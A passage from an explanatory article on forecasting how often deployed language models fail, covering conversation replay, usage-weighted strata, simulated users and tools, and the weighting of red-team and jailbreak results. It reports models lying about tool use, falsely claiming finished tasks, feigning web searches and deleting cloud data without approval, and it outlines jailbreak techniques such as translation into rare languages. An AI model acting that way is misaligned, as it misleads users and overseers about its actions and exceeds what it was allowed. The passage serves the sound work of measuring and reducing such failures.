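Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations. Even if each had a different combination of values, they would cover only 2% of the full table. They would still be plenty for estimating most of the 1,919 parameters.

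The network is smaller because it makes assumptions that may be wrong. This one assumes that the user's aim does not depend on the language once the subject is known. If attackers switch to less common languages because the model's safeguards are weaker there, the network will assign too few attacks to those languages, and the estimated failure rate will be too low. Letting the aim depend on the language as well as the subject raises the total to 10,469 parameters, which is still manageable. The harder problem is a shortage of examples. If one conversation in 100,000 is an attack, 1.3 million conversations contain only about 13 attacks, too few to show how attacks are distributed over 20 languages.

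A classifier, usually another language model, has to judge a user's aim, whereas a program can calculate an aircraft's climb rate from its track. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared a model's labels for users' aims with their own on 90 conversations. On average, about 23% of the labels the model assigned were wrong. Like a grader's false alarms, such mistakes matter most for rare categories, and they can make attacks seem many times as common as they are.

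The tester needs actual text as well as labels. The numbers sampled from an encounter model determine two flight paths, but many conversations fit the description "medical question in Portuguese from a persistent user", and the language model may be much more likely to fail in some of them than in others.

### Three sources of test cases

Testers can replay logged conversations, write or collect prompts for each stratum and weight the results, or have a language model play the user.

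| | Replay | Weighted strata | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Text of recent conversations | Each stratum's share of use, and prompts for each | Scenarios, and real conversations for comparison |
| Can produce | Real situations at their natural frequency | Estimates for rare uses, without access to private conversations | New situations, and users who react to the new model |
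| Cannot produce | Situations missing from the logs | Strata that nobody has defined | Natural frequencies |
| Sign of error | Replaying the current model does not reproduce its real failure rates | Failure rates vary widely within a stratum | Simulated conversations differ from real ones |

### Replaying logged conversations

Williams and colleagues call their version of replay *deployment simulation*. They draw user turns at random from recent traffic, keep each conversation up to that point, and have the new model write the next response. They don't have to choose which variables to model, because real conversations already combine language, subject and length naturally.

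Language-model developers have far more recordings than aviation engineers did, but their recordings also contain few examples of the rarest failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes experiments in which the method could not be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

Replay also keeps the old model's responses in the conversation. If the new model would have refused a request three turns earlier, the user might have given up or tried another approach instead of continuing the logged conversation. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this offers little reassurance about failures that occur only after a user has tried several ways around a refusal.

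A developer can test the set-up by replaying the current model's conversations through the same model. Because the users' requests are the real ones, any difference from the real failure rates, beyond chance, comes from the replay. After releasing the new model, the developer can run it on both the old and the new conversations to measure how changes in what users ask affect the failure rates.

The distribution also depends on when the conversations took place. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations in Claude's chat product, which Anthropic attributes partly to winter holidays. February's conversations would therefore underrepresent homework for a busy part of the school year. Williams and colleagues used data from periods of up to three months, but later analysis suggested that using only the most recent data might have been better.

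Outsiders can replay WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to let their conversations be published in return for free access to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues found WildChat informative but less accurate than OpenAI's recent data.

### Weighting strata with usage data

A tester without access to private conversations can use published statistics on how often people use a model for each purpose. Anthropic collects such statistics with a tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of the tool's privacy protections, a language model extracts the main features of each conversation and removes personal details. The tool then groups similar conversations, and other models summarise each group and check the summary for private information.

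To protect privacy, the tool also discards small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, that threshold would remove any use rarer than one in 5,000. *Urania* (2025) describes a similar method that has a mathematical privacy guarantee and outputs only keywords that several conversations share. These tools are therefore much better at measuring common uses than rare attacks.

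In 2026, Anthropic gave three outside research groups access to results that its tool had produced from about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic altered or removed categories that described how users got around Claude's safeguards. This affected less than 5% of categories and conversations in each study, but a tester who wants to weight red-team results would need those categories.

The pilot also revealed a problem with the labels, which Claude assigns by answering a researcher's question about each conversation. If the question is badly worded, Claude puts conversations into the wrong categories, and the mistakes are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. The outside researchers tested their questions on WildChat first, but some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which contains less casual and creative use.

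Deciding how finely to divide the traffic is also difficult. In its January report, Anthropic (2026) counted more than 3,000 work tasks, with the ten most common making up 24% of conversations. Each of the others averages about one conversation in 4,000. If every task were its own stratum, showing that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 in each would take about 3,000 trials per stratum, or 9 million in total. Testers therefore have to merge strata. Merging causes no bias if the test prompts cover the merged tasks in the same proportions as real traffic. Prompts that testers write themselves may not, and then the failure probability needs to be similar throughout the merged stratum.

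Grouping by subject may not achieve this. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) instead grouped 1,253 difficult benchmark questions mainly by which of 18 models failed them. Most of the 25 groups mixed questions from different benchmarks. Saban then tested how well a small sample of questions could rank the groups by how badly another model did on them. With 50 questions spread over the groups, the rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, compared with 0.64 for questions spread over the benchmarks and 0.34 for random ones. With 100 questions, spreading them over the benchmarks worked as well as spreading them over the groups. To use such groups as strata, a tester would also have to measure how often each occurs in real use, because usage statistics count subjects and tasks.

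### Simulating users

Simulated users can react to the new model's responses, which logged users can't. The main concern is that they may not behave like real users. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 airline and retail tasks, with the same customer-service agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. An evaluation with the most lenient simulator would therefore underestimate the agent's failure rate by about two-fifths.

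Simulated customers were more cooperative than people and gave more information at the start. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's messages, and 1% were short, compared with 29%. The people were paid participants playing a role, so real customers with money at stake might be even less patient.

Liu and colleagues found similar differences in ordinary chats. They compared seven simulators with 1,000 real conversations on 16 subjects, using eight measures such as message length, feedback and emotion. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while general-purpose models playing users wrote between 309 and 2,102. Simulated users also gave much more praise. For job applications, real users mostly asked the chatbot to write or edit something, but GPT-4o mini playing the user tended to ask for advice on how to do it.

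Better prompts or training may make simulated users more realistic, but neither is reliable yet. Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a persona for GPT-5 mini that was intended to be more realistic. Some features moved closer to human behaviour, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Training on real users' messages may also produce a simulator that is realistic in only some settings. UserLM, which was trained this way, was the most realistic simulator overall in Liu and colleagues' comparison, although some of the test conversations came from WildChat, the source of its training data. In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks, it scored only 62.0, against 76.0 for the best simulator, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

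*SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes more favourably that simulated users can be an effective and cheap substitute for people in evaluating assistants. The findings are compatible if the purpose is to compare assistants. A simulator that raises every assistant's success rate by 14 percentage points still ranks them correctly but gives the wrong failure rate for each. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues measured harmful outputs, but simulated users who rarely push back probably also trigger too few of the failures that depend on a persistent or angry user.

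### Agents and their tools

Replay is harder when the model uses tools. A log of an agent's work records the results of the old model's commands. If the new model runs a different command, the log does not contain the result, which may depend on files, websites and databases that have since changed. Williams and colleagues note that recreating all of these may be infeasible, and that giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

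They therefore had another language model, GPT-5.4, simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 records of work that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The tool simulator had four aids:

- The original run. If the new model makes the same tool call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, including any temporary fault.
- A copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator can run commands that don't need a network or other outside systems.
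- A searchable database of tool calls and responses from other conversations.
- Read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the start of a task and two continuations: the real run and a simulated run by GPT-5.5. Without the aids, the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, this rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

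One judge's failure to tell the runs apart does not establish that the tools responded correctly. The researchers had improved the simulator's instructions over eight rounds against the same kind of judge, although they also strengthened the judge. A plausible but wrong response could change the failure rate without looking suspicious. For example, the simulator might report a successful deletion where the real system would have refused permission. Replaying GPT-5.4's work with GPT-5.4 itself is a more direct check. OpenAI reports that the resulting misbehaviour rates matched the real ones "just about, within error bars".

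The simulator is probably least reliable when the new model behaves most differently from the old one, because the original run is then a less useful guide. The 120,000 records came only from tasks for which OpenAI had the complete code, so the result may not hold for agents that work mainly with email, websites or payment systems.

### Missing traffic

Replay and usage statistics both describe only the traffic that a developer is able and allowed to analyse. In their ChatGPT experiments, Williams and colleagues left out users who had opted out of having their data used to improve models, as well as Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, and all Enterprise, API and Codex traffic. For technical reasons, they also left out conversations with file attachments. OpenAI's usage statistics also exclude users under 18, deleted conversations and banned accounts. Excluding banned accounts probably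 makes deliberate misuse look rarer than it is. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, warns that the figures probably under-represent business and technical uses.

More data of the same kind does not fill these gaps. Suppose the logs cover 70% of turns and contain 10 failures per 100,000 turns. If the model fails three times as often in the other 30%, the overall rate is 16 per 100,000. Developers can usually count the turns they left out even if they can't read them, so they can at least calculate how much the overall rate would change under different assumptions about those turns. Businesses that use a model through the API could also replay their own logs.

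Logs can't include uses that don't exist yet. Aviation engineers had this problem with small drones, and it can arise with language models whenever a release adds a new ability. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new evaluations, and added monitoring before restoring limited access. A limited release like this provides the first logs of a new kind of use, although employees may give the model different tasks than customers later will.

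## Testing forecasts from replayed conversations

Replaying old conversations through a new model gives a failure rate before the public has used the model. Williams and colleagues treated these rates as forecasts and compared them with the rates they later measured in ChatGPT. Their study covers four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026, using about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

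### From old conversations to a forecast

In deployment simulation, the new model writes the next response to a random sample of logged conversations. Williams and colleagues call the logged text before that response the *prefix*. Three steps turn the responses into a forecast and test it:

1. Run an automated audit over the responses to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
2. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze the grader's instructions for each kind, and use the share of responses it flags as the forecast.
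3. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real traffic, and audit that traffic too.

The list had 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search or falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 graded the responses, and for those nine categories it also read the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

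The same grader produces both the forecast and the outcome, so an accurate forecast means only that the simulation predicts what the grader will flag, and those flags may be wrong. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), for example, OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from conversations caused its grader to flag fabricated facts where there were none.

The study contains 60 forecasts, one for each of 20 categories in each of three releases. The researchers made the 40 forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively, but fixed the 20 for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes.

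### Predicting which failures would become more common

Simulation did best at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The difficult prompts cover nine of the disallowed-content categories. In those nine, there were 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Across all 20 categories, simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes of that size.

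In three of the 13 cases, the difficult prompts could not detect a change in extremism because OpenAI's models never failed the extremism prompts. Without those three cases, simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. For the 14 smaller changes, neither method did much better than guessing, with 8 and 9 right.

Simulation predicted the wrong direction for only one of the large changes, sexual content in GPT-5.2. The simulated rate fell from 56 to 38 per 100,000 turns, while the real rate rose from 53 to 89.

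Difficult prompts are also a poor guide to how often failures occur. GPT-5.4 failed 21% of the difficult harassment prompts but about 0.06% of real turns, a 330-fold difference. To predict real failure rates from the test results, the researchers fitted a line for each category through the results of three earlier models. GPT-5.4 failed none of the difficult prompts about non-violent crime, so the line predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 turns. The simulation predicted 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4.

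### The previous model's rates as a rival forecast

Developers can also forecast that failure rates will not change. Before measuring GPT-5.4's real rates, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that simulation would be more accurate than this forecast, but it was not.

They scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed outcome. If *p* is the forecast rate and *q* the observed one, the score is

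> −[*q* × log *p* + (1 − *q*) × log(1 − *p*)]

and lower is better. Simulation had the better score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. To test whether simulation was better on average, the researchers took the difference between the two scores in each category and calculated how often random plus and minus signs would favour simulation at least as much. The answer was 66% of the time (p = 0.66), so the data give no support to the hypothesis.

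These are six of the 20 categories, in failures per 100,000 turns:

| Failure | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

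The score gives more weight to common failures, so a few categories largely determined the result. A 2.5-fold error on fabricated facts hurt the simulation's score more than a 21-fold error on calculator hacking, a much rarer failure in which the model misuses its web browser. The simulation's large gain on lying about tools almost cancelled its loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for nearly 90% of the remaining shortfall.

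Over all 60 of the study's forecasts, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But any forecast that roughly captures which failures are common and which are rare will correlate well, because some failures are a hundred times as common as others in every release. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates carried over unchanged. Both have a median error of a factor of about 1.5.

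Williams and colleagues point out that simulation is more useful where rates change. Its forecasts were more accurate than the previous rates in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. However, a developer does not know before release which categories will change. In eight categories, the forecast differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The real rate then moved in the forecast direction in five of these, but it rose in the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), where the simulation had forecast a fall.

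The researchers predicted whether a rate would rise or fall by comparing the forecast with a simulation of the old model, which avoids some of these mistakes. GPT-5.2's real harassment rate was 56 per 100,000, but its simulated rate was 37.6. Compared with the simulated rate, the forecast of 36.5 for GPT-5.4 implies almost no change, which is close to what happened.

Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low.

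Even so, a developer who assumes that failure rates will stay the same gets no warning of an increase. The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. A developer who had relied on the old rates would have learned of the increase only from real users.

### How the preregistered forecasts changed

Williams and colleagues seem to have filed their first GPT-5.4 forecasts a day after the model's release, though they describe the filing as before release. They filed on 6 March 2026, but OpenAI's system card for the model is dated 5 March, and the measurement period, which was to start seven days after release, began on 12 March. The filing still came before any of the measured conversations.

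The researchers then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. They did not look at the outcomes until the next day, so they could not have adjusted the forecasts to fit them. But they made these forecasts six weeks after release, too late to inform the decision to release.

After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in the comparison data. They had made an error in converting the difficult-prompt results into rates, and they had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes had made simulation look better than it was. The table gives the p-values at each stage:

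| Stage | Simulation against previous rates | Simulation against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Revised forecasts, corrected data | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The last figure is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The first forecasts did not significantly beat either alternative. In its June announcement, OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as preregistered without mentioning the revision.

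The revision did not improve every forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published at release, estimated that 99.9534% of responses would comply with its harassment policy, which means 46.6 violations per 100,000 responses. The April forecast of 36.5 was further from the real rate of 63.4.

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. GPT-5.2 did it in 11.0 of every 100,000 turns, and the simulation forecast that GPT-5.4 would do it in 1.7. The real rate was 35.2. Chance cannot explain the gap between the forecast and the real rate, which comes from about 250 cases in 700,000 turns. If the simulation used all of the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, its forecast corresponds to about three cases, whereas a true rate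 of 35.2 would have produced about 70.

A forecast can go wrong because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4 after release. That gave them three comparisons:

- **Environment error**, which comes from the simulation, is the difference between GPT-5.4's simulated rate on its own conversations and its real rate.
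- **Prefix error**, which comes from the change in conversations, is the difference between GPT-5.4's simulated rates on GPT-5.2's conversations and on its own.
- **Full error** is the difference between GPT-5.4's simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, which is the forecast, and its real rate.

The first two multiply to give the third:

> real rate / forecast = (real rate / simulated rate on new conversations) × (simulated rate on new conversations / forecast)

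The researchers found that with a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The full error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. So even if the researchers had known exactly what users would ask GPT-5.4, the simulation would have predicted at most about 4 cases per 100,000.

The two errors can also cancel. Suppose the real rate is 40, the simulated rate on new conversations is 20 and the forecast is 40. The forecast matches the real rate, but only because it is double the simulated rate, which is half the real rate. The next forecast may be far off if only one of these errors changes. A forecast that matches the real rate after release is therefore weaker evidence than a good match in both comparisons, forecast to simulated rate and simulated rate to real rate.

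Williams and colleagues suspect that most of the environment error arose because they generated responses with different software from the one that serves ChatGPT, a problem they say they have since fixed. They find this encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do. The small prefix errors come from successive GPT-5 models released a few months apart, and the researchers warn that these results are not evidence about a model with substantially new abilities.

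The real rate also varies from week to week. In the typical category, this variation during a single model's use was larger than the change in the average rate from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of the weekly variation.

### How rare a new kind of failure the audit could find

The graders detect only misbehaviour that someone has already described, so finding anything else depends on the audit. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in ChatGPT over these four releases. The audit found it in simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, so it could have been found before release. After GPT-5.4's release, the audit of real conversations found nothing new.

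An audit that finds no new kinds of failure rules out only those common enough to appear in the sample. Williams and colleagues put the limit at about 2.9 per 100,000 turns, assuming the audit would detect any new kind of failure that occurred at least 10 times in 700,000 turns.

Dividing 10 by 700,000 gives 1.4 per 100,000, but this is not the limit. A failure with exactly that true rate would occur 10 times on average, and by chance it would occur fewer than 10 times in about 46% of samples. The researchers wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any new kind of failure. They allowed for up to ten new kinds, which leaves a 0.5% chance of missing each one. By the Poisson distribution, the chance of seeing fewer than 10 cases falls to 0.5% when the expected number is 20:

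> 20 / 700,000 ≈ 2.86 per 100,000

At a billion turns a day, a new failure just below this limit would occur more than 28,000 times a day.

The limit also depends on the audit noticing every kind of failure that occurs 10 times among 700,000 responses. The only evidence for this is one failure, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, which was fairly common. If the audit needed 50 cases to notice a pattern, the same calculation would give a limit of 10 per 100,000. An audit of only 200,000 simulated responses before release would give the same limit, even if 10 cases were enough.

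### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's data, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data. WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure 63.9% of the time. This is better than guessing, but a developer or regulator could not rely on it for a single category.

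Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. Predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.65 on a logarithmic scale, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Replaying WildChat conversations reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at roughly its real rate, even though the conversations were more than a year older than the model. The failure apparently did not depend on new ways of using ChatGPT.

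Prediction errors in six categories were about 37 times as large as in the rest. Sheahan and Carroll link these six, which include lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work, to work with tools. WildChat has few conversations involving such work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user turns, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

Outsiders usually cannot read a model's chain of thought either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error in the misalignment categories only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, because a grader can hardly tell that a model is hiding its doubts without seeing them in the chain of thought.

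Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four developers. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of 55 pairs. This supports using WildChat to rank models, but it does not validate the rates for other developers' models, because Sheahan and Carroll had no real traffic from those developers for comparison. They also acknowledge that the judge, an OpenAI model, may have scored OpenAI's models more favourably.

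### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts but has had trouble checking them. In April 2026, it forecast about 56 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.5 and warned that its estimates sometimes had significant biases. By July, it had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

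OpenAI forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol, about a sixth of its forecast for GPT-5.5, but found no significant difference in harassment when it simulated the two models side by side. Most of the apparent drop therefore probably came from changes in simulation and grading. It is reasonable for developers to improve the simulation, but to check an old forecast they also have to keep the old graders and run them on the new traffic.

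OpenAI forecast how GPT-5.6 Sol would differ from GPT-5.5 by comparing two simulations. It expected disallowed sexual content to rise by 40% and disallowed mental-health responses to fall by about 40%. It tested for changes at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories, so about one in ten unchanged categories would seem to have changed.

OpenAI also measured the environment error by replaying GPT-5.5's conversations through GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, where several errors were too large to be due to chance. This check cannot reveal an environment error that affects only the new model, such as one that arises when the new model uses a tool in a way the old one did not.

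The closest thing to a confirmed forecast since GPT-5.4 concerns coding agents. OpenAI replayed tasks with simulated tools and found that GPT-5.6 Sol took actions a user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than the older model did. Monitoring of employees' real use showed an increase of similar size. However, some of the replayed tasks came from employees' use of an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast wasn't based only on the older model's traffic. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that the next model, GPT-6 Astra, received about half as many high-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

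Outsiders cannot rerun the main study because the conversations are private, so another company would have to repeat it on its own traffic. Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, simulates conversations with its customer-service agents before releasing the agents, but it does so to find faults rather than to forecast failure rates. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes batches of 100 simulated conversations that take less than ten minutes and have exposed failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. Nubank relies on live results for release decisions. A batch of 100 without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%.

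## Weighting red-team results by how often the situations occur

Replayed conversations measure common failures well but contain few attacks. Red-team exercises contain many, but testers choose them without regard to how often users attempt them. Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations could test risky conversations more often than they occur and then correct for the oversampling. For attacks, this requires knowing both how often an attack succeeds and how often people try it. Red teams measure only how often attacks succeed, and published success rates are often poor measures of this.

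### What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate is usually the share of goals an attacker achieves, such as getting instructions for a phishing website, rather than the share of attempts that succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the rate has a clear meaning only if testers specify what counts as success, which distribution of goals they sample from, and what the attacker is allowed to do. Even then, the rate covers only harmful goals and doesn't measure how often people pursue them.

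The number of tries can matter more than the method of attack. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study had allowed its own method 392 responses per goal and the rival method only one. Chouldechova and colleagues also gave Llama 2 160 supposedly harmful prompts, unaltered, 50 times each, with a setting that made its responses very random. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. In an earlier comparison on the same model, which used a different grader, the best of 17 *jailbreaks* (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards) had scored 88%.

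*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon et al., 2026) found that the number of tries can reverse the ranking of two attacks. An attack that repeatedly rewords the request beat one that wraps it in a science-fiction story by 32 percentage points when the rewording attack could use up to 25 responses and the story attack got one. When both were limited to five, the rewording attack lost by 50 points. For that second comparison, the researchers also cut the rewording attack's parallel searches from five to one, so the limit on responses may not explain the whole reversal.

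The choice of grader made an even larger difference. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and graded the responses in three ways. The attack succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a search for refusal phrases, 62.7% according to a trained classifier, and 2.7% according to a language model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. Of the 50 responses the researchers read, 31 merely translated the request back into English, which the phrase search counts as a success because it contains no refusal.

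Even a fairly accurate grader can make two equally safe models look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give this formula for a single response per goal:

> expected measured rate = (share of real successes the grader catches) × (true rate) + (share of failed attacks it wrongly flags) × (1 − true rate)

In their example, attacks on two models succeed 50% of the time, and the grader judges 80% of each model's responses correctly. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models, so the measured success rates are 46% and 60%.

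The prompts may not be harmful either. One widely used set includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked its ten prompts about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly break the policy in only one case.

Some red teams instead count how many queries it takes to find a serious weakness. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Anthropic's filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In about 198,000 attempts, red-teamers found one method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions, a rate of about 5 discoveries per million attempts. This rate measures how hard the method was to find. Multiplying it by the number of attacks in real use would not reliably estimate how many succeed,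 because someone who already has the method may succeed on most tries.

### A worked conversion

To convert a red-team result into an incident rate, an analyst needs the success rate per turn for the attacks that users actually make. This table uses nearly the same invented numbers as the first example of a chat assistant, but attacks are ten times as common:

| Traffic | Share of turns | Failure rate | Failures per 100,000 turns |
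|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.99 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 |
| Ambiguous | 0.0099 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| Attack | 0.0001 | 1 in 5 | 2.0 |
| All | 1 | | 2.2 |

Attacks are one turn in 10,000 but cause 91% of the failures. The total therefore depends heavily on how common they are:

| Attack share | Failures per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 |

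The frequency of attacks affects the total more than any other number in the calculation. If the failure rate for ordinary traffic were ten times as high, the total would rise only to 3.1. Even an attack success rate of 100% would raise the total only to about 10. Finding out whether attacks are one turn in 1,000 or one in 100,000 will therefore improve the estimate more than spending another month refining the red team's 20% success rate.

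Ordinary traffic still needs testing, because the table assumes its failure rate is known. Testing 10,000 ordinary conversations without a failure would leave an upper bound of 30 failures per 100,000 turns, far more than the table's total. Replay is better for this stratum, because 700,000 replayed conversations without a failure would lower the bound to about 0.4 per 100,000 turns.

### Multiplying a benchmark result by query volume

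*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) does not weight failure rates by how often each situation occurs. Broadwater took 90 prompts from a safety benchmark, five from each of 18 risk categories, and sampled 100 responses to each prompt from several models. Multiplying each model's average failure rate by 100,000 queries gave 19,504 expected failures for Google's Gemma 3N E4B and 7,821 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

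These figures would be incident rates only if everyone's queries resembled the benchmark. If one query in 10,000 did, those queries would produce about 2 failures per 100,000 total queries for Gemma and 0.8 for GPT-OSS. Failures in other traffic would add to these, but the 90 prompts do not measure them. Broadwater calls the calculation a first-order approximation and says the failure probabilities depend on the conditions tested, but readers could easily mistake the headline numbers for forecasts.

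The result also depends on what counts as a failure:

| Counted as a failure | Gemma, per 100,000 | GPT-OSS, per 100,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
| Also, no explicit refusal | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
| Also, gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

Most of GPT-OSS's failures under the broadest definition are incoherent text, which may be a nuisance but doesn't help anyone commit a crime. If the model also produces incoherent text in response to ordinary requests, those failures could far outnumber all the others.

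Red-team results that aren't weighted by how often each situation occurs may rank two models in the wrong order. The benchmark gives weapons and advice in regulated industries equal weight, although users probably ask about medicine and law far more often. Suppose model A fails on 30% of weapons requests and 1% of requests for regulated advice, while model B fails on 5% of each. With equal weights, A's failure rate is 15.5% and B's is 5%. If 95% of real requests in these two categories are for regulated advice, A's rate falls to about 2.5%, while B's stays at 5%.

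### Choosing the weights

The simplest method is to weight results by stratum, as in the worked conversion. The estimate is right only if the red-team cases in each stratum resemble its real traffic. Red-teamers are usually more skilled and persistent than the average user who tries a jailbreak copied from a forum, so their success rate may be several times too high for the stratum as a whole. Dividing attacks into copied jailbreaks, improvised attempts and expert campaigns would reduce this error, but would require estimating each group's share of traffic.

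Importance weighting avoids dividing prompts into strata, but it requires each prompt's probability in real use and in the red-team test. Nobody knows either probability for a prompt that a person wrote. An analyst can estimate the ratio of the two by training a classifier to tell logged prompts from red-team prompts, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a prompt a 1% chance of coming from the logs, the prompt's weight is 0.01/0.99, or about 0.01.

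Weighting works badly when the red-team prompts hardly overlap with real queries. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two popular sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. A classifier would separate such sets easily, so most red-team cases would get a weight near zero and a few would get very large weights.

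The *effective sample size* shows how much information remains:

> effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If 990 of 1,000 cases have a weight of 0.01 and the other 10 have a weight of 10, the effective sample size is about 12. Strata are usually better in this situation. They rely on a cruder assumption, but a reviewer can read and dispute it.

Some red-team cases have no counterpart in the logs at all. Giving them a weight of zero would discard what may be the red team's most important finding. There are three better options:

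- **Merge the case into a broader stratum.** A new cipher attack could join all attempts to disguise a request, if its success rate is similar to theirs.
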